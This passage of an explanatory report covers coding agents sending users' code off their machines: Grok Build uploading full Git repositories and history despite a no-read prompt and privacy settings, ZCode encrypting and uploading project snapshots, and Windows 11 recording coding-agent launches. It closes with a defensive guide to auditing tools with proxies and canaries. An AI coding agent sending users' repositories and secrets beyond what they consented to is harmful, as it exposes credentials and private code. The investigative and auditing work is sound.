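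The client also put the contents of the files it had read into a session archive and uploaded it through the storage channel. cereblab copied an archive from the upload queue before the client sent it and found the same secrets inside. The model did not need this second copy to answer the prompt.

The Pragmatic Engineer describes the secrets as unencrypted, but cereblab says only that the client did not redact them. TLS protected them on the way to the server. The fake values in the test didn't look like real keys, so the client could have had a filter for common key formats that the test never triggered.

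### The file the agent was told not to open

In the main experiment, cereblab put a canary in a file called `never_read_canary.txt` and gave Grok Build the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." The client sent a 152,102-byte git bundle through the storage channel, and the server accepted it. cereblab ran `git clone` on the bundle and recovered 47 files, the project's full history of four commits, and the exact text of the canary.

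The same test on a second, unrelated repository produced a bundle of 31,743 bytes. cereblab recovered that project's canary too.

The Git history can be more sensitive than the current files. Suppose a developer commits a database password in March and deletes it in April. A bundle made in July still contains the March version, and anyone who clones the bundle can retrieve the password. The Hacker News therefore advised Grok Build's users to replace every credential in their Git history, as well as any the agent had read.

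The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, points out that the capture does not show that the model disobeyed its instructions, as some people thought. The program contains xAI's own code for packaging and uploading a workspace, and nothing suggests that the model requested the upload, so an instruction to the model could not have prevented it.

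### The 12 GB test

To see whether the upload had a size limit, cereblab tested repositories from 64 MB to about 12 GB, filled with random data, which does not compress. The client sent the smaller repositories in a single upload and the larger ones in many pieces. cereblab kept only the log of the largest test.

| | Model requests | Storage channel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 5 | 83, including one check for duplicates |
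| Total sent | 196,705 bytes (192 KB) | 5,476,228,005 bytes (5.10 GiB) |
| Largest request | 60,394 bytes | About 75 MB |
| Server's response | Four apparently refused, over a usage limit | All accepted |

cereblab stopped the capture while the client was still uploading, so 5.10 GiB is a minimum. The log does not show whether all 12 GB would have gone through.

Nearly all of the storage traffic was in 73 pieces of about 75 MB each. Together they were about 27,800 times the size of the model requests. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) gives a ratio of 26,000, apparently calculated from rounded figures.

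This ratio means the upload was not ordinary context for the model. Random data cannot be compressed from 5 GiB to 192 KB, so the model cannot have received the files through its own channel. Resending the conversation does not explain the volume either, because that would have made the model requests large, and they were small. The data was also too large for a prompt. At roughly four bytes per token, the unit in which models process text, 5.10 GiB is about 1.4 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the limit of a model that accepts one million.

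The client also kept uploading the repository to storage after the account reached its free usage limit and the server began rejecting model requests.

The ratio is much less useful as a measure of excess. Axios compared the upload with the data the coding task required, but most of the model requests were refused, so hardly any of the task took place. The size of the upload also depended on how much random data cereblab had put in the repository. For the small project with 47 files, the bundle was only about three times the size of the 48 KB model request from the earlier test. The 12 GB test shows that the mechanism could move gigabytes, but cereblab did not unpack the 75 MB pieces, so the evidence of what it moved comes from the two recovered bundles.

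### A measurement that missed the traffic

cereblab had first reached the opposite conclusion, that the large archives failed to upload and the client then deleted them. That was based on nettop, a Mac utility that measures network traffic by program. It showed less than 1 MB leaving the process that cereblab was watching.

The figure was misleading because it left out traffic from the separate process that coordinated the uploads. Some uploads could also go straight to Google through presigned web addresses, which have temporary permission to upload built in, so counting only the traffic to xAI's host would have missed them.

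cereblab also withdrew an argument based on the upload queue. An earlier draft had treated the emptying of the queue as proof that the files had left, but the client emptied it both when an upload succeeded and when it gave up. The final analysis relies on requests that the proxy captured and the server accepted.

One of the confirmations has the same problem. A user called wetlink, commenting on cereblab's analysis, had an identical copy of the program. Its local log recorded the client queuing 339 repository uploads from four folders, one of which was the user's entire home directory, but this does not prove that the uploads reached xAI.

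### Training and ignored files

cereblab did not prove that xAI trained models on the code. Axios also listed as unknown how many users the uploads had affected, how long xAI stored the data and whether anyone had looked at it.

The tests also left open whether Grok Build uploaded git-ignored files. Developers often list `.env` in `.gitignore` to keep Git from tracking it, but the secrets file in cereblab's tests was tracked, and no test included an ignored one. The Hacker News states that ignored files stayed out of the bundle if nobody had ever committed them. Git bundles do work that way, but the client's code and logs also refer to ordinary compressed archives of the workspace, which could include files Git does not track.

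There are hints that they did. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran Grok Build in a home directory and saw it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". Few people keep those in Git. cereblab also reports that the first project had 298 files in one test, while the bundle from it contained 47. cereblab doesn't explain the difference, which may come from untracked files. This evidence is weaker than a captured archive with an ignored canary file inside would be.

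### xAI's account

cereblab found no description of the upload in the installation script or the introductory instructions, but had not searched all of xAI's documentation. xAI's *Enterprise Deployments*, a guide for companies, did not mention it in June 2026 either. The guide divided the handling of a session's data into six phases, from the user's prompt to the end of the session, and none of them was a repository upload.

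The guide also listed the hosts a company had to allow, with storage.googleapis.com included only as a fallback for downloading the program. All the uploads in the 12 GB test went to cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, which the guide listed as essential because the client uses it to reach the model. A company that blocked every optional host would still have let the uploads through. In August xAI was still publishing the same host list and six phases.

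The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. That can't have been literally true, because the agent's model ran on xAI's servers.

xAI responded to the disclosure on X. For teams with zero data retention, a promise not to keep data after answering, the company said that "no trace and code data is ever retained". According to the statement in CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), use through an API key followed the same rule. Other users could run a command called `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete data they had already synced.

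Musk wrote that keeping some data was "actually helpful for debugging issues" and that the company always respected privacy settings. In a later announcement, quoted by Willison, xAI acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default for users without zero data retention. It said this default had been off since 12 July, and that when data upload was disabled, "this choice was respected."

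Most of these statements are about how long xAI kept the data, but the main complaint was that the client had sent it at all. cereblab used consumer accounts, so its captures do not show what the client sent for teams with zero data retention.

The debugging explanation is plausible for some of the data. wetlink's log shows the client queueing a snapshot of the project before and after each turn, and an engineer could use the two snapshots to reproduce a bad edit. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that Git history and `.env` files are no use for debugging. That is a little too strong, since a wrong setting in a `.env` file can cause a failure, but it's hard to see why debugging would routinely need years of history or working passwords. The client could also have asked permission to upload a project after a failure. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the client took everything.

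### Which settings stopped the upload

The client uploaded the repository even when the account setting "Improve the model" was off, because that setting covered the use of data for training. The client uploaded the bundle with 47 files after cereblab had turned the setting off, and the server's settings still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`.

The uploads stopped on 13 July. The Hacker News reports that cereblab tested the same version six more times and saw none. xAI's server was now returning `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`. The developer Peter Dedene reported receiving the same `disable_codebase_upload` flag. xAI did not confirm that the change covered every account or that it was permanent.

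| Setting | Where it is set | What it controls | Did it stop repository uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | User's account | Use of data for training | No |
| `/privacy` | Client | Retention of coding data | No |
| Zero data retention | Team account | Retention of prompts, code and traces | Not tested |
| `disable_codebase_upload` | Local configuration file | Whole-repository uploads | Yes, in wetlink's test |
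| `disable_codebase_upload` and `trace_upload_enabled` | xAI's server | Repository and session uploads | Yes, in six tests |

wetlink tested the local settings by deliberately turning uploads on through environment variables. The setting against repository uploads still blocked them. wetlink first reported that two other settings, for session archives, had no effect, and then retracted this. The environment variables from the test had been overriding the configuration file. With those variables removed, both settings worked.

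xAI's claim to have respected users who disabled uploads therefore has some support. The client obeyed the local settings, and wetlink found the two for session archives in the configuration guide that came with the program. But a developer who had turned off "Improve the model" could easily have believed that the code was staying put.

The company's recommended command, `/privacy`, did not end the uploads. cereblab tested it and found that it did not block the data the client sent. cereblab objected, CBINEWS reports, that the server's flag had protected everyone regardless of their choices, and that uploading should have been off by default. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), a summary of changes to the public source code, confirms that by 28 July the command opened a setting for coding data and did not change the telemetry and trace-upload settings.

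xAI also added Grok Build to its security FAQ that day, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The October version, SpaceXSI's *Security*, describes `/privacy` as a way to turn off retention. It adds that users see a screen asking them to let the company keep data to improve the product and model. That is a clearer request for consent than the July version of the client made, but the FAQ does not say whether refusing stops the client from sending the data.

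Musk promised that xAI would have all previously uploaded user data "completely and utterly deleted". Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) notes that outsiders have no way to check this. Even if xAI deleted everything, someone could have copied a password beforehand, so affected developers still had reason to replace their credentials.

### Whether xAI could restart the uploads

On 15 July xAI published Grok Build's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Willison counted 844,530 lines. xAI released them in a single commit, so the public history does not show when xAI added the upload or who asked for it.

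Reports disagree about whether xAI could restart the uploads from its servers. The Hacker News says it could, citing an analysis of version 0.2.99 in which the upload code was still present and only a server flag disabled it. Willison found that the public source still contained code for uploading to Google's storage, but the function for uploading session data always returned an error. Changing a flag would not remove that error, so xAI would have to release a new version to restore the function. Huxiu describes the same error but says xAI could in theory restart the uploads without updating the client, which does not follow for the function Willison examined.

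Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different code. The analysis of 0.2.99 covered the program users had installed, while Willison read the public source. xAI first labelled that source 0.1.220-alpha.4, an earlier version number than the one cereblab had tested. On 16 July it changed the label to 0.2.101, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). A file in the public source identifies the internal revision that the source came from, but outsiders can't use it to check that the two match because they can't see xAI's internal code.

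The Stochastic Parrot searched one revision of the public source and found the same fixed error, with no mention of `disable_codebase_upload` or "git bundle". This supports Willison's reading, but a text search can miss code that, for example, passes "bundle" to Git as a separate argument. If xAI has removed or renamed the `disable_codebase_upload` setting, wetlink's local protection may do nothing in newer versions.

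The public source code suggests that a server-side flag alone could not restart the session upload. It is harder to tell whether this is true of the installed program. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026) describes a release from 4 September that still handles "trace uploads" at the end of a turn. When a script runs the client for a single task, the client now allows at least about 150 seconds on exit to finish these uploads. The release notes do not specify what the traces contain or whose sessions produce them. The traces may include no repository files, but xAI had not removed every upload mechanism.

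The difference between a flag and a new version matters little to most users, because Grok Build updates itself automatically, as wetlink found. xAI could restore the upload in a new release, and those users would receive it without doing anything. Developers can avoid this by compiling the client from source they have examined and controlling its updates. Companies can also lock settings in a system file that xAI says its remote settings cannot override, though this helps only if the installed version still supports those settings.

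### The same test on other tools

cereblab also tested three rivals. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but its test with a realistic task hit a usage limit before it finished. The Gemini result therefore covers much less of the tool's normal behaviour.

The Stochastic Parrot later ran a similar test on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three times each. It planted canaries in four places and found none in any request. It also looked for the signature of a git bundle, because a bundle compresses its files and makes any canary in them unreadable. The only large request outside the model channel was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, with no file contents.

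Three runs are too few to rule out occasional uploads. If a tool uploaded the repository in half of its sessions, all three runs would miss it one time in eight. More runs on the same account might not help, because a server-side flag could give that account the same result every time. The Stochastic Parrot limits its claim to one prompt, one machine and default settings. The Pragmatic Engineer goes well beyond this evidence when it says that Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI have never violated users' trust in this way.

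The tests show that Grok Build behaved differently from its main rivals under similar conditions, and that a coding agent can work without uploading the whole repository. However, searching for canaries and bundle signatures would not detect a repository that the client had encrypted before sending.

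## September to November 2026: ZCode's encrypted snapshots and Windows records of coding agents

On 18 September 2026, two months after the Grok Build disclosure, ferstar (2026) reported in *Inside ZCode* that a second coding agent had copied a developer's whole repository, including its Git history, encrypted the copy and tried to upload it to Alibaba's cloud storage. The agent, ZCode, is a desktop program made by Z.ai, a Chinese AI company also known as Zhipu. cereblab had been able to unpack Grok Build's uploads and read the files inside, but ferstar could not open ZCode's archive because only Z.ai had the key.

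### The archive and its file list

ferstar, a paying customer, was freeing up disk space on a laptop when ZCode's data folder turned out to take up more than 700 MB. One encrypted file accounted for 313 MB of that. A small state file named a commercial project as the source and gave the size of the packaged files as 345 MB. It labelled the archive a "baseline", or full snapshot, and counted 564 failed uploads. The repository was 10 GB in all, but the client had left out `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded dependencies, and a few other items.

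The client had also saved a readable list of 42,411 packaged files. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) gives ferstar's breakdown of the files by size. The megabyte figures below are calculated by applying those shares to the 345 MB total.

| Part of the project | Share | Approximate size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.git/lfs/` | 56.8% | 196 MB | Cached copies of large files, such as images |
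| `.git/objects/` | 29.6% | 102 MB | Committed versions of the project's files |
| `.git/logs/` | 0.2% | 0.7 MB | A local record of branch movements, including undone work |
| Source code and documents | 13.4% | 46 MB | The current files |

The `.git` folder made up 86.6% of the total. More than half of the archive was a cache of large files in that folder, some of which may have been current versions, so the news reports that call the whole folder history may be wrong. The code's own history was in the 102 MB of committed objects.

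ZCode's filter for secrets excluded file types that commonly hold keys, such as `.pem`, and files over 1 MB. However, the client applied its rules in order, and the rule that let in the `.git` folder came before both exclusions, according to *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The filter would have kept a private key called `server.pem` in the project folder out of the archive, but if the developer had ever committed that key, the archive would have included a copy in the Git history.

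### From the project folder to Alibaba's storage

The logs gave no upload address, so ferstar unpacked the client's code and reconstructed the process:

1. The client asked Z.ai's server, zcode.z.ai, for permission to upload a snapshot.
2. The server replied with temporary credentials for Alibaba's storage, a maximum size and a public encryption key.
3. The client packed the project into one compressed file and encrypted it.
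4. It sent the result straight to Alibaba's storage, without passing it through Z.ai's own servers.
5. Alibaba's storage notified Z.ai's server, which registered the snapshot.

ferstar also found that the running program had connections open to Z.ai and to two Alibaba storage nodes, which fits this account.

The client took a snapshot before it sent each prompt and another when a task finished. ferstar counted up to 62 snapshots in a single active session. Deleting the waiting archive helped only briefly, because the client made a new one within half an hour. ferstar's remedy was to lock the folder so the client could no longer write to it.

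Another developer, Feng Ruohang, found that the client requested upload credentials with every prompt and uploaded only if the server granted them. Z.ai could therefore start or stop collection remotely, as xAI did.

### A key that only Z.ai held

ZCode combined two kinds of encryption, AES and RSA. AES encrypts and decrypts with the same key and is fast enough for large files. With RSA, anyone who has the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The client generated a temporary AES key, encrypted the archive with it, and then encrypted that key with the RSA public key from Z.ai's server. Once the client discarded its copy of the AES key, nobody could open the archive without Z.ai's private key. ferstar tried every private key on the computer, and none worked.

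The evidence about the archive's contents comes from the client's code and the file list, because neither an intercepting proxy nor a canary could have revealed what was inside.

ferstar argued that a key only the server can use "serves exactly one purpose", which is to let the server read the code whenever it wants. The design does show that Z.ai could read any snapshot it received, so calling the upload encrypted was no assurance of privacy from Z.ai. It doesn't show that anyone at Z.ai read one, or planned to.

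Encrypting the archive this way also had an ordinary benefit, since it would have kept Alibaba's staff, who ran the storage, or an intruder in the storage account from reading it. Z.ai says the uploads were for writing documentation about a project, and a server has to read the project to do that. ferstar's argument is stronger against the other purposes Z.ai gave, restoring earlier sessions and versions. A client can do both from a local copy, but it could not have restored anything from this archive without the server's help.

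The snapshots would have been valuable for training. Comparing one taken before a prompt with one taken after the task would show how the agent changed the code, and ZCode's undo feature could show whether the developer kept the result. 虎嗅网 makes this argument but considers an aggressive product decision and careless engineering a more likely explanation. A company that wanted training data could have collected just the prompts and edits, without paying to store hundreds of megabytes of cached files. Z.ai says it never trained models on the data.

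### Which snapshots arrived

The 313 MB archive never reached Z.ai. 吕 (2026), in *一个313MB加密包，撕开智谱等AI编程工具安全暗门*, attributes the 564 failures to the archive's size, which would be consistent with the size limit in the server's reply. Stan (2026) writes in the summary line of *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that ZCode uploaded this archive, but writes in the article itself that it was still waiting to be sent.

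ferstar then tested a small public repository. The server accepted a snapshot listing 538 files, which came to about 15 KB after compression and encryption, according to 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026). That is only 28 bytes per file, too little for the full contents of an ordinary repository. Either the files were nearly empty or the archive held just some of them, perhaps the changes since an earlier snapshot. The test is good evidence that the upload channel worked, but it doesn't establish that a large project's full history ever got through.

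Feng repeated the investigation on another Mac. At least one of the snapshot records for four projects had a mark that the client writes only after the server confirms receipt. Stan reports that Feng saw at least three files uploaded. The two figures may count different things, but either one means that ferstar's test was not an isolated case.

Businesses have made larger claims. Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a paying customer that makes office software, said the dispute affected six of its projects, the largest being 410 MB. If a size limit stopped ferstar's archive, it may also have stopped the archive of the 410 MB project.

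In a formal letter on 20 September, Chengming said it had still detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September, after updating the client on the 16th. 杨 (2026), in *企业发函追责，智谱 ZCode 事件进入“合规拷问”*, reports that Chengming therefore doubted Z.ai's claim to have fixed the problem. But Z.ai made that claim on the evening of the 18th, after the detected uploads. Chengming's finding suggests that the 16 September update had not stopped the uploads, but it does not show whether a fix later that week worked.

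### Two switches and the privacy policy

ZCode's settings had two switches that a developer might have expected to stop the uploads. ferstar compared both with the code.

| Switch | What it controlled | Did it stop packaging and uploading? |
|---|---|---|
| "Optimise experience" (优化体验) | Whether Z.ai could train models on the data | No |
| "Repository snapshot index" (仓库快照索引) | Whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it | No |

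The client loaded its snapshot component every time it started, and the only condition for taking snapshots was that the developer had logged in. As with Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting, refusing a particular use of the data did not stop its collection.

The second switch was more misleading than the first. Its name refers to repository snapshots, so someone who turned it off had good reason to think there would be none.

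The English version of ZCode's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submitted "through conversation". That wording includes a prompt, an attached file and arguably the files an agent reads to answer, but it is hard to read as covering a background copy of a whole project. The policy also provided for separate notice and consent if a new feature collected information without a direct or reasonable connection to the original purpose.

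### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised within hours. It traced the problem to a "code repository indexing" feature, which built an index on the developer's machine. ZCode used the index to restore sessions, return to earlier versions and run Repo Wiki, a tool that writes documentation for a project. According to 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), the company said that generating a wiki page could trigger an upload, that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready, and that the feature had been on by default after launch. Z.ai said it had fixed the problem, and it gave every user an extra reset of their weekly usage allowance.

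This explains why code might go to a server, but not what ferstar found. The client took snapshots around every prompt, whether or not the user wanted a wiki page. Z.ai's documentation now says that Repo Wiki does not read the `.git` folder and sends only filtered code when needed, so the feature can work without that folder, which made up most of the archive. The apology did not explain why earlier versions packaged it.

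Z.ai knew about the upload, and its programmers were evidently maintaining it as a normal function two days before ferstar's article. The release notes for version 3.12.2, dated 16 September, listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot upload". That line disappeared from the public release notes after the dispute began.

### The new client and the outside checks

On 21 September Z.ai said that version 3.14.0 no longer included Repo Wiki or the code that made and uploaded snapshots. It published ZCode's source on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, as xAI had done with Grok Build. ferstar tested the new client and saw no scan of the whole repository, no encrypted archive and no upload.

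The source release is useful for examining the new client but much less so for investigating past uploads. ferstar asked whether the public code included the old upload files, and Z.ai had not answered when 吕's article appeared that evening. Even the complete old client would not show what Z.ai's servers did with a snapshot after decrypting it.

By 21 September, Z.ai was reporting results from the outside review it had promised. According to the company's summary in 凤凰网's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and its contents, and found no function in the new client that could send out a repository snapshot.

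By 24 September Z.ai had still not published the full reports, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). It also had not disclosed whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the snapshots. Someone could have copied or read the files before Z.ai deleted them, so the empty storage area doesn't rule out access. It is also unclear from the published summary whether the storage area still held any customers' snapshots when Z.ai began clearing it. If it did, the company had not destroyed all the data immediately after use.

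Z.ai may be able to answer some of these questions from other records. Its server registered each snapshot on arrival, so unless Z.ai deleted those entries too, it could tell customers which of their projects it had received. Chengming gave Z.ai until 10 October to provide access logs and proof of deletion, and to explain how it kept the private key and whether the data had left China. Nearly 400 developers had also joined groups seeking refunds or answers.

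Z.ai also announced a no-retention option for its model platform, which users would have to apply for. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) lists exceptions for batch jobs, uploaded files and data kept for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Like other promises of zero data retention, the option would not have stopped ZCode's client from sending a snapshot.

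### Coding agents in Windows diagnostic data

In November, Li (2026) found a much smaller kind of data collection in Windows 11, described in *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools*. Li had asked an AI agent to search recent Windows components for undocumented features. The agent found a list of program names, including `codex.exe`, `claude.exe` and `cursor.exe`, in a file called MissionControlAggregator.dll. Li then traced how Windows used these names.

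Windows already generates internal events when programs start and when people use them. The component receives these events and compares each program's filename with its list. It has four slots for agents that run in a terminal, five for desktop agents and twelve for broader groups of developer tools, such as compilers. It can also recognise terminal agents running in Windows' built-in Linux system. The events include how long a program ran and how much the user interacted with it, but the component appears to discard those details. It reports one bit per slot, 21 in total, showing whether it saw a matching tool during the reporting period.

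Li tested this by copying the Windows command prompt, renaming the copy `codex.exe` and running it. According to Antipov's *Битва за кошельки программистов. В Windows 11 обнаружили новый механизм телеметрии* (2026), the resulting report gave the terminal agents a value of 4. Each terminal agent in Li's list has its own power of two, starting with 1 for Copilot, 2 for Claude and 4 for Codex. If Claude had also run, the total would have been 6.

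The test also shows the record can be wrong, because any program called `codex.exe` counts as Codex. A renamed copy of the real Codex would presumably go unrecorded. For some of the older developer tools, such as Python, the component also checks the publisher.

Li found no prompts or source code in the report. It can reveal that someone on the machine used Claude or Cursor, but nothing about their project. That could still matter to a developer whose employer or client forbids such tools. It could also matter to Microsoft's competitors, since Microsoft sells Copilot and could use the reports to measure how popular their products are. Microsoft has not publicly explained the record's purpose.

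### One test machine and an optional setting

All the evidence that the feature was active comes from one virtual machine. Li had not turned on the check for coding agents there, and Windows listed it as an experiment. The same check was off by default in the public installation image, so it is unclear how many Windows computers make these records. KIberblick's *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten* (2026) noted on 17 November that no other expert had confirmed the finding and that Microsoft had not commented.

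Li found the report in the queue for upload to Microsoft, marked as optional diagnostic data, and concluded that Windows sends it. That is likely, since the queue exists for that purpose. However, *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, notes that Li's published evidence doesn't show an outgoing connection. Li's finding still goes further than the 2016 finding about Visual Studio, which concerned only a local log in the same Windows system.

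Users can turn off optional data by switching off "Send optional diagnostic data" in Settings, under "Privacy & security" > "Diagnostics & feedback". Given the record's label, this should keep it out of the upload queue, although Li did not publish a test with the setting off. Microsoft says users can make this choice when they first set up Windows. On a fresh copy of Windows 11 Home set to the United States, Li found the switch already on before changing any privacy setting.

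Microsoft also offers a Diagnostic Data Viewer, which displays the events on a machine. An event can appear there before Windows has uploaded it, so its appearance does not prove transmission either. By 22 November nobody had publicly checked whether the viewer displays the coding-agent record.

Microsoft's guide for organisations says optional data can include "which programs are launched on a device, how long they run". That wording is broad enough to cover the record Li found, but it does not mention that Windows looks for particular coding agents.

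Microsoft's list of required data, which the guide indicates Home and Pro users cannot turn off, includes a related event called `Segments.Cohorts`. It sorts users by the apps they use, and the only category it reports is "IsDeveloper". The record Li found is called `Segments.SubCohorts`, so it may subdivide that category, but Microsoft has not explained how the two are related or how it decides who is a developer. If someone turns off optional data, Windows may therefore stop reporting their use of Claude or Codex but still report that they are a developer.

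## How a developer can audit a coding tool

cereblab tested Grok Build with a laptop, an intercepting proxy and some fake secrets, and a developer can examine most other coding tools in the same way. The safest place to do it is a fresh virtual machine with no real passwords, keys or private code. If the tool copies the whole disk, it gets nothing of value. A nearly empty machine also produces little traffic of its own, so the tool's connections are easier to recognise.

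### Listing the expected traffic

The developer starts with the vendor's current documentation and lists each host the tool should contact, the data it should send there and the setting that should stop the transfer. Without this list, the developer can't tell a documented upload from an undocumented one in a capture of the tool's network traffic.

A developer may need to check more than one page of a tool's documentation to identify its network traffic. Anthropic's data usage page did not mention Datadog in May 2026, but in December Anthropic's network configuration page listed two Datadog hosts for optional telemetry. A developer who had read only the data usage page could have mistaken the Datadog traffic for an undisclosed channel.

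The list should include calls that continue after the user opts out of telemetry. Codex checks for updates when it starts, unless the user changes a setting described in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. The company behind the coding agent Cline says the agent still contacts company servers to sign users in, check server-side flags and run requests on the company's own model services. Claude Code may contact Anthropic directly to check whether a faster mode is available, even if a company routes the tool through its own gateway.

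### Building the test repository

The developer then creates a disposable Git repository and puts a different random canary in each of four places, so that a match shows which material the tool sent.

| Canary | How to plant it | What a match in the traffic means |
|---|---|---|
| Opened file | Put it in a file the task requires | Normal in a model request |
| Unopened file | Put it in a tracked file the task does not need | The client copied or indexed the file, or a command printed it |
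| Ignored file | Put it in a file that `.gitignore` lists, and never commit it | The client or a command read files that Git does not track |
| Deleted history | Commit a file, then delete it in a later commit | The client or a command sent Git history |

Testing with the ignored file would have shown whether Grok Build uploaded secrets that Git did not track, which cereblab's tests left unresolved. The developer can also put a fifth canary, formatted like a real access key, in the opened file. If the ordinary canary arrives intact and the key-formatted one does not, the client probably filters known key formats.

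The repository also needs filler, such as 500 committed files of random data at 100 KB each (50 MB in total). Random data does not compress, so a copy of the repository will be about as large as the original. Small files work better than one big file because clients limit file size. ZCode's filter excluded files over 1 MB, and cereblab found a limit of 1 GiB per file in the settings xAI's server returned. Each run should use new random data, because Grok Build checked for duplicates and might not have sent the same files again.

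### Capturing every process

Setting a proxy address in the terminal doesn't force a program to use it. Pye solved this by making the proxy the sandbox's only route to the internet. A developer can also record all the machine's network packets while the proxy runs, then compare them with the proxy's log. Any outside destination that appears only in the packet record received traffic that bypassed the proxy.

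*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined packet capture with a proxy to detect malicious MCP servers. It also blocked UDP traffic on port 443, which some programs, including Claude Desktop, can use for QUIC, a protocol that may bypass the proxy.

Their results are a good reason to watch the network as well as the tool's output. They added 29 kinds of attack to tools from 139 real MCP servers without changing the tools' descriptions or answers. Scanners that examined only descriptions, inputs and outputs caught almost none of the attacks. A small model trained on the network traffic scored 0.995 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

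The recording has to cover the whole machine, since cereblab first missed Grok Build's uploads by watching a single process. Some of Claude Code's traffic can also be missed, because its background agents run under a supervisor process that stays running after the terminal closes and keeps the settings of whichever terminal started it. If that terminal had no proxy address, the agents' traffic will bypass the proxy without warning. Anthropic recommends putting the address in the user's settings file instead.

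To decrypt the traffic, the developer adds the proxy's certificate to the operating system's trusted certificates. If Claude Code runs on an older version of Node.js, it needs the certificate in a separate setting. Claude Code can also compress its requests, which prevents a plain text search from finding a canary. The developer can decompress the data before searching it, or turn compression off by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_GZIP_REQUEST_BODIES=0`.

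A developer can also record requests inside the client before it encrypts them. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) added a few lines of JavaScript to Claude Code that replaced its standard function for web requests with one that also saved each request and reply to disk. This method needs no certificate, but it can miss traffic from other processes or from code that makes requests another way.

### Choosing the runs

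Three kinds of run separate background traffic from the traffic a task needs:

- **Idle.** Open the project and type nothing. Fifteen minutes is a sensible minimum, because Cursor, for example, checks for changed files every ten.
- **Trivial prompt.** Use cereblab's "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Any file contents in this capture need an explanation.
- **Real task.** Ask for a repair that requires the opened file but no search of the whole project, since a search could print the other canaries.

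The capture should continue for several minutes after the tool closes. Grok Build, for instance, can take more than two minutes to finish its uploads on exit.

The developer then repeats all three runs with each privacy switch on and off. For a tool with five switches, testing the default settings and then changing one switch at a time takes 3 × (5 + 1) = 18 runs, while testing every combination takes 3 × 2⁵ = 96. The shorter plan is usually enough, but it can miss a switch that works only when another is also off.

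Restarting the whole tool between runs prevents false alarms. In Cline's desktop and command-line versions, some telemetry continues after the user opts out, until both the program and a background process restart. Old environment variables can also override the configuration file, as happened in wetlink's first test of Grok Build, so the developer should clear them too.

### Reading the capture

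A developer should first search for the canary in the opened file. If the real task required that file and its canary doesn't appear in any model request, either the capture or the search has failed, so finding none of the other canaries doesn't show that the tool didn't send them.

The search should also cover encoded copies. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the same canary has three possible encodings, depending on its position in the file. Archives need unpacking first, and `git clone` will open a git bundle. File names and hashes are also worth searching for, but finding one does not show that the tool sent the file's contents.

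If the unopened file's canary does appear, the agent may have read the file itself. Claude Code keeps a readable transcript of each session on the user's machine for 30 days by default, and the developer can check it for that read. Zechner found in 2025 that these transcripts left out the client's standing instructions and its requests to a smaller model, so they can't replace the capture.

Next, the developer compares how much data the client sent with how much the task needed. Suppose the client makes ten requests, each with 50 KB of standing instructions, and the task involves 30 KB of files. Even if every request includes all the files, the total is about 10 × 80 KB = 800 KB, plus earlier replies and command output, so a 50 MB upload would need another explanation.

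For a sharper test, the developer gives the trivial prompt in two copies of the repository, one with the filler and one without. If the client sends 0.2 MB from the copy without filler and 50.2 MB from the copy with it, it has almost certainly sent the filler. An increase of only 50 KB, or about 100 bytes per file, would better fit a list of file names and hashes. Encryption barely changes a file's size, so this test could have exposed an upload like ZCode's even though nobody outside Z.ai could open the archive.

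The tool's data folder may contain uploads that have not been sent yet. One list that cereblab copied from Grok Build's queue included a canary file that nobody had asked the agent to open, and other data showed where each file was to be stored. A usage limit interrupted that run before the file contents were sent, so the queue showed only what the client had prepared to upload.

A developer can look for hidden marks by comparing two model requests byte by byte. Zechner ran successive versions of Claude Code with the prompt "hello" and published the differences in the instructions each version sent to the model. The client assembles those instructions as it runs, so Zechner could not simply extract them from the program file.

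Comparing text on screen can miss lookalike characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, a plain apostrophe is the single byte 27, while the three lookalikes that Claude Code substituted are E2 80 99, CA BC and CA B9. The developer also has to recreate the conditions that trigger a mark. Claude Code's mark required a custom server address, which an intercepting proxy doesn't set.

General AI models are unreliable at detecting suspicious traffic. When Yuan and colleagues gave raw traffic to leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the models classed between 26.5% and 34.4% of harmless tools as malicious.

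### What each method can find

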